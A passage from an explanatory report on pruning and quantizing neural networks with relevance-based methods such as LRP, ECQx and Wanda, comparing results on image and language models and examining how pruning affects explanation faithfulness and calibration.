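The table shows the largest share of components that Hatefi and colleagues could delete while keeping 95 per cent of the original accuracy. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

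| Network and components | LRP tuned for pruning | Integrated Gradients | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 57% | 33% | 26% |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66% | 39% | 47% |

These networks had been trained to recognise 1,000 categories, but this test covered only three. When the test covered all 1,000, two older designs, including a version of VGG-16, could lose only a few per cent of their filters before accuracy clearly fell. The vision transformer, a newer design, could lose about 20 per cent of its components. The method is therefore most useful when someone gives a general network a narrow job, such as sorting three kinds of part in a factory.

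The LRP settings that produce the most faithful heatmaps are not always the best for pruning. On the vision transformer, Hatefi and colleagues could delete 51 per cent of the attention heads with an LRP variant known for faithful heatmaps, 64 per cent with the ε-rule, which tends to produce noisy ones, and 66 per cent with the tuned version. They suspect the noise averages out when they add up relevance over a whole component. A developer who prunes successfully with LRP therefore still has to test whether its heatmaps are faithful.

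### ECQx: choosing which weights to round to zero

A standard network stores each weight in 32 bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so quantization has to replace each weight with one of those. The obvious choice is the nearest value. Becking and colleagues' method, ECQx, also considers how well the file will compress and how relevant the weight is. For each permitted value c, it first calculates a cost:

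cost(c) = (w − c)² − λ × log₂(P_c)

The first term is the squared distance between the weight w and the permitted value c. The second is the entropy term, where P_c is the share of the layer's weights nearest to c. Compression software gives common values short codes, so a value shared by half of the weights needs about one bit, and one shared by a quarter needs about two. The setting λ determines how much a smaller file matters relative to accuracy. Most weights lie near zero, so the entropy term pushes even more of them to zero.

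ECQx then multiplies the penalty for setting a weight to zero by a factor based on the weight's LRP relevance. The factor is above 1 for relevant weights, which makes them less likely to be set to zero, and below 1 for irrelevant ones.

Suppose the permitted values are −1, 0 and 1, and that 25 per cent of the weights are nearest to −1, 50 per cent to 0 and 25 per cent to 1. For a weight of 0.52, −1 is too far away to matter. With λ = 0.1, the costs of assigning that weight to 0 or 1 are as follows.

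| Costs included | Cost of 0 | Cost of 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.270 | 0.230 | 1 |
| Distance and entropy | 0.370 | 0.430 | 0 |
| Both, relevant weight (factor 1.5) | 0.556 | 0.430 | 1 |
| Both, irrelevant weight (factor 0.5) | 0.185 | 0.430 | 0 |

Becking and colleagues repeat this calculation throughout a further round of training. They keep a full-precision copy of the weights, update it after each batch of examples and assign the permitted values again. A weight that ECQx has set to zero can therefore take a nonzero value again if it becomes relevant.

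They tested versions with 2 to 5 bits per weight. The best-known result is for a VGG16 network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. With 4 bits per weight and 94.67 per cent of the weights at zero, its file shrank by a factor of 103, from about 60 megabytes to 584 kilobytes, while its accuracy fell by only 0.10 percentage points.

Without relevance, the same method made the file 102 times smaller, but accuracy fell by 1.23 points. LRP therefore preserved about one point of accuracy, but nearly all of the compression came from the short codes and the zeros. The benefit was less clear on a network that recognises spoken commands. With about 80 per cent of the weights at zero, the version with relevance lost 0.34 points of accuracy instead of 1.40, but its file was a quarter larger.

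The figure of 103 also measures file size, not speed or electricity use. A device must decode the compressed file before it can run the network. Calculating relevance made training take 1.2 to 3.2 times as long, depending on the network. Becking and colleagues call this an upper limit because they had not optimised their software.

The small network was still a black box, with about 800,000 nonzero weights. Wachter and colleagues had found even 941 weights hard to convey.

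### Pruning language models by relevance

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied LRP to individual weights in language models. They calculated each weight's relevance on 128 general text samples and set half of the weights to zero, without retraining. They compared LRP with two simpler methods. One removes the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the signal it receives.

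| Average accuracy on a set of tasks | TinyLlama | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 59.7% | 63.9% |
| Half removed, by size | 41.4% | 51.3% | 38.8% |
| Half removed, by LRP | 44.7% | 54.7% | 55.2% |
| Half removed, by Wanda | 45.5% | 55.9% | 57.1% |

LRP was much better than weight size alone but slightly worse than Wanda on all three models. Wanda also needs less computation because it only runs the model forwards, while LRP adds a backward pass. Hatefi and colleagues report that LRP can overtake Wanda when it has more reference text. For general compression, though, a developer has little reason to start with LRP, which is more complicated.

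LRP did better than Wanda at finding the parts of a model that perform one task. Hatefi and colleagues tested this with sentences like "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should continue with "Anna". On a small OPT model with 125 million weights, LRP could remove more of the network than Wanda before the model failed at this task.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence that LRP can locate important components. Using the same kind of sentence, they compared quick estimates from LRP and plain gradients with the results of activation patching, which measures a component's effect by swapping in its activation from another prompt, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped "Texas" for "California". Patching every component separately takes many runs, whereas LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. For one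 type of layer in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.956 for LRP and 0.006 for plain gradients. This difference was especially large, but LRP also did better across the eight models they tested.

Hatefi and colleagues then used relevance to remove unwanted behaviour. They calculated each neuron's relevance on ordinary text and on 93 prompts that led OPT to write highly toxic replies, and deleted neurons that mattered much more for the toxic replies. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of the total, made the replies significantly less toxic on average without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. However, the toxicity results they report are for the same 93 prompts they used to choose the neurons. A test on new prompts would show whether they had removed a general tendency or only these replies.

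### Switching off attention heads one at a time

Language models alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each word separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (June 2026), Sheth, Lin and colleagues proposed measuring each head's importance by switching it off.

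They gave the model several hundred reasoning problems and measured how much its error rose when they removed each head in turn. From this they gave each head a factor, from 1 for the least important to 10 for the most important. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by its head's factor, then set the weights with the lowest scores to zero. A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, so it would be removed after a weight of 0.1 in the least important head, which scores 0.1.

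The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3 in per cent, with Wanda's result first and the new method's second.

| Test | Original | 10% removed | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.5 | 59.5 / 71.5 | 72.1 / 65.4 | 1.7 / 0.5 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 69.5 | 65.0 / 65.5 | 60.5 / 63.1 | 51.7 / 6.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 81.1 | 68.7 / 74.2 | 43.9 / 70.8 | 8.5 / 30.1 |

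The new method won five of the six comparisons with 10 and 20 per cent of the weights removed. On a second model, Mistral, it won four of six, but the differences were at most 1.5 points. Some results look erratic. With Wanda, Llama-3 scored 12.6 points higher on mathematics with 20 per cent removed than with 10 per cent. Sheth and colleagues counted an answer only if the last line had the required format, so some of the differences may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

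Llama-3's performance collapsed at 50 per cent. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 6.9 per cent suggests that the model usually failed to give a valid answer. Sheth and colleagues blame their treatment of the feed-forward layers. They gave each layer the average score of the attention heads beside it instead of measuring the layer's own importance. Mistral did better at 50 per cent, and their method beat Wanda on all three tests.

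Switching off heads one at a time can also make two heads that do the same job both look dispensable, because the model still works when only one is off. Pruning both damages the model.

### When the importance scores are wrong

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) examines how reliable such scores are in four small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two have about 1.5 billion weights and two have about 7 billion. At each size, one model had learned from a larger reasoning model and the other was an ordinary chat model.

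Mishra measured a head's importance by replacing its output with its average output and checking how much worse the model predicted a chosen piece of text. That text could be the final answer or the reasoning before it. Using the answer hardly works, because the reasoning normally ends by stating it and the model only has to copy it. All four models gave the correct answer tokens a probability of more than 99 per cent with the reasoning, and between about 19 and 29 per cent without it.

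Removing a head therefore hardly changes how well the model predicts the answer. In the two models that learned from a larger one, a single head received at least 96 per cent of the total importance. A developer who used this ranking would keep that head and choose which others to delete almost at random.

Mishra then pruned each model once with each ranking and tested it on at least 500 school mathematics problems. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the ranking used answer tokens instead of reasoning tokens.

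| Model | Heads removed | Extra loss of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, learned from a larger model | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| 1.5B, ordinary chat model | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| 7B, learned from a larger model | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| 7B, ordinary chat model | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The effect is clear for the small models. For the 7B models, Mishra repeated the experiment three times instead of five, and the results varied too much to show whether the effect holds. Part of the loss came from badly formatted replies. On the small models, only 56 to 64 per cent of replies had a usable format after pruning with the answer-based ranking, compared with more than 97 per cent with the other ranking.

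Even pruning by the better ranking left the models impractical to use. Mishra compared the rankings at the number of removed heads where the better one had already cut accuracy to about half of the original. For the first model, that meant removing about 12 per cent of the heads. The comparison is therefore between a badly damaged model and a nearly useless one, and a developer who prunes less would probably see a smaller difference.

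Developers often check a pruned model by measuring how well it predicts text, because this is quicker than marking its answers, but here that check would have hidden the problem. On both 7B models, the answer-based ranking gave slightly better predictions of the reasoning text, even though the chat model got fewer answers right on average.

Mishra also scored single neurons in the feed-forward layers, but the scores were mostly noise. When Mishra calculated them separately on two halves of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.059. The correlation was 0.367 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. Importance scores were therefore not reproducible for groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

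One reason is that the effect of removing a group of neurons can differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one. Mishra examined 50 groups of 100 neurons. Judging by the summed individual effects, removing any of the groups should have improved the model's predictions, but removing the whole group made them worse in 45 cases. The loan example had a milder form of this problem, because removing income and debt together had a different effect from the sum of removing each alone. The neuron estimates came from a gradient-based shortcut that matched real removals only moderately well (a correlation of 0.65), so a better estimator might lower the threshold of 100.

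These results do not refute the earlier pruning studies. Mishra checked Sheth and colleagues' method and found that it does not use the flawed answer-based target. Hatefi and colleagues scored parts even smaller than neurons, and their pruned models still worked far better than models pruned by weight size. A set of weights can be a reasonable choice overall even if their individual scores are unreliable. But a developer should not claim that one high-scoring neuron explains the model's reasoning.

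Mishra's results conflict with the idea of a separate reasoning circuit that developers could protect. Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance on other text from its importance for reasoning. Removing the top 1 per cent of these "reasoning-specific" neurons increased the error on reasoning text by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1 per cent of generally important neurons. A circuit for completing a sentence with the right name may be easier to isolate than one for mathematics. This part of the study covers only one family of models.

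### What pruning does to explanations

Tropeano and colleagues studied the reverse effect in the experiment mentioned earlier that used comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They took five language models with 4 to 8 billion weights and removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers, one at a time, starting with those whose output was most similar to their input. At each step, they tested the model on eight datasets and used LIME and Shapley values to explain its answers to 200 texts from each dataset.

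They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose 100 answers fall into two of these groups. In the first, 60 answers have an average confidence of 90 per cent and 80 per cent are right. In the second, 40 answers have an average confidence of 60 per cent and 65 per cent are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

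Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. The explanations were less predictable, as these results for LIME show. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and ARC Easy contains school science questions.

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
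| Llama-3, BoolQ | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2, BoolQ | 0 | 0.777 | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| | 8 | 0.765 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Mistral, ARC Easy | 0 | 0.809 | 0.266 | 0.155 |
| | 8 | 0.798 | 0.280 | 0.160 |

Removing a single layer from Llama-3 left its accuracy on BoolQ almost unchanged but cut comprehensiveness by more than three-quarters. After three more layers were removed, comprehensiveness had nearly recovered. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on which layers are missing, because some carry more useful information and others more noise, but they did not test this.

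By their count, explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method. They did so in every combination for Mistral and the two Qwen models, but in only half of those for Llama-3. Calibration got worse in 31 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Faithfulness fluctuated independently of accuracy in 24 of 30 combinations for datasets about positive and negative opinions, but in none of the 30 for multiple-choice questions. Answers in the opinion datasets are very short, often a single token, so a small disturbance affects the measured confidence more.

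The count of 67 probably overstates the damage, because comprehensiveness depends on the model's initial confidence. If removing the words an explanation names as most important lowers a model's confidence from 95 to 55 per cent, comprehensiveness is 0.40. For a pruned model that starts at 65 per cent and also drops to 55, it is only 0.10, even if the explanation named the right words. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that lower confidence may account for part of the decline.

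The sufficiency scores help distinguish these possibilities. A general loss of confidence should lower both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as happened with Llama-2 in the table. When one layer was removed from Llama-3, comprehensiveness fell but sufficiency rose, so both scores got worse. A loss of confidence alone cannot easily explain this, so it is better evidence that the explanations had become less faithful.

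Pruning changed the measured faithfulness of the explanations, but someone reading them would probably not notice, because they stayed plausible. Four people marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of texts, and the explanations agreed with their markings almost as well after pruning as before. The annotators often disagreed with one another, though, so this comparison would miss small changes.

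Hatefi and colleagues' 2024 study of image networks found a closer link between performance and explanations. They pruned a vision transformer that had to recognise two breeds of corgi and compared its heatmaps before and after. The change in the heatmaps correlated at 0.99 with the loss of confidence. When the tuned LRP guided the pruning, the heatmaps lost the background and a neighbouring cat before they lost the dog. With random pruning, the dog's mouth and ears could disappear early.

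This does not contradict Tropeano and colleagues, because Hatefi and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Confidence can fall far before the answer changes, so it may give an earlier warning than accuracy. But a heatmap that stays the same is not necessarily faithful, and this test covered only one network and two dog breeds.

Tropeano and colleagues studied only one way of pruning. Removing single weights, as Wanda and LRP do, might affect explanations differently, and the researchers know of no study that compares these effects. They used only one prompt wording per task. The models they tested are small compared with today's leading ones, which may have more redundant layers.

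### Pursuing both goals at once

Tropeano and colleagues' results show that it is risky for a centre like the one in Dresden to treat explainability and efficiency as separate projects, with one team explaining a model and another making it smaller. If a bank tests the explanations of its full model and then installs a pruned version in its branches, it has to repeat the tests on the pruned model, even if accuracy has not changed, because the original tests don't apply to the model that now makes the decisions.

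Tropeano and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness and calibration during pruning and undoing any step that harms them too much. Such checks could have caught the missing layer in Llama-3, but they need a lot of computing. The study took more than 6,000 GPU hours, partly because LIME and Shapley values require running the model many times. A company that answers millions of questions with the smaller model can recover that cost. A small firm would do better to test only the version it intends to use, on its own task.

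The right method also depends on whether the centre wants a smaller model or a faster one. Setting single weights to zero, as Becking and colleagues did, is enough for a smaller download, but a faster model usually requires removing whole filters, heads or layers. A faster model also makes explanations faster, so if it runs in half the time, LIME's 5,000 runs take half as long.

Saxony's manufacturers may benefit most from relevance scores when adapting a general network to one narrow task, where LRP had its clearest advantage. Their engineers could choose reference pictures of their own parts, prune the network, and check on new pictures that it still relies on the part rather than the background. To compress a general language model, they could start with Wanda, which needs less computation and did slightly better than LRP in Hatefi and colleagues' comparison.
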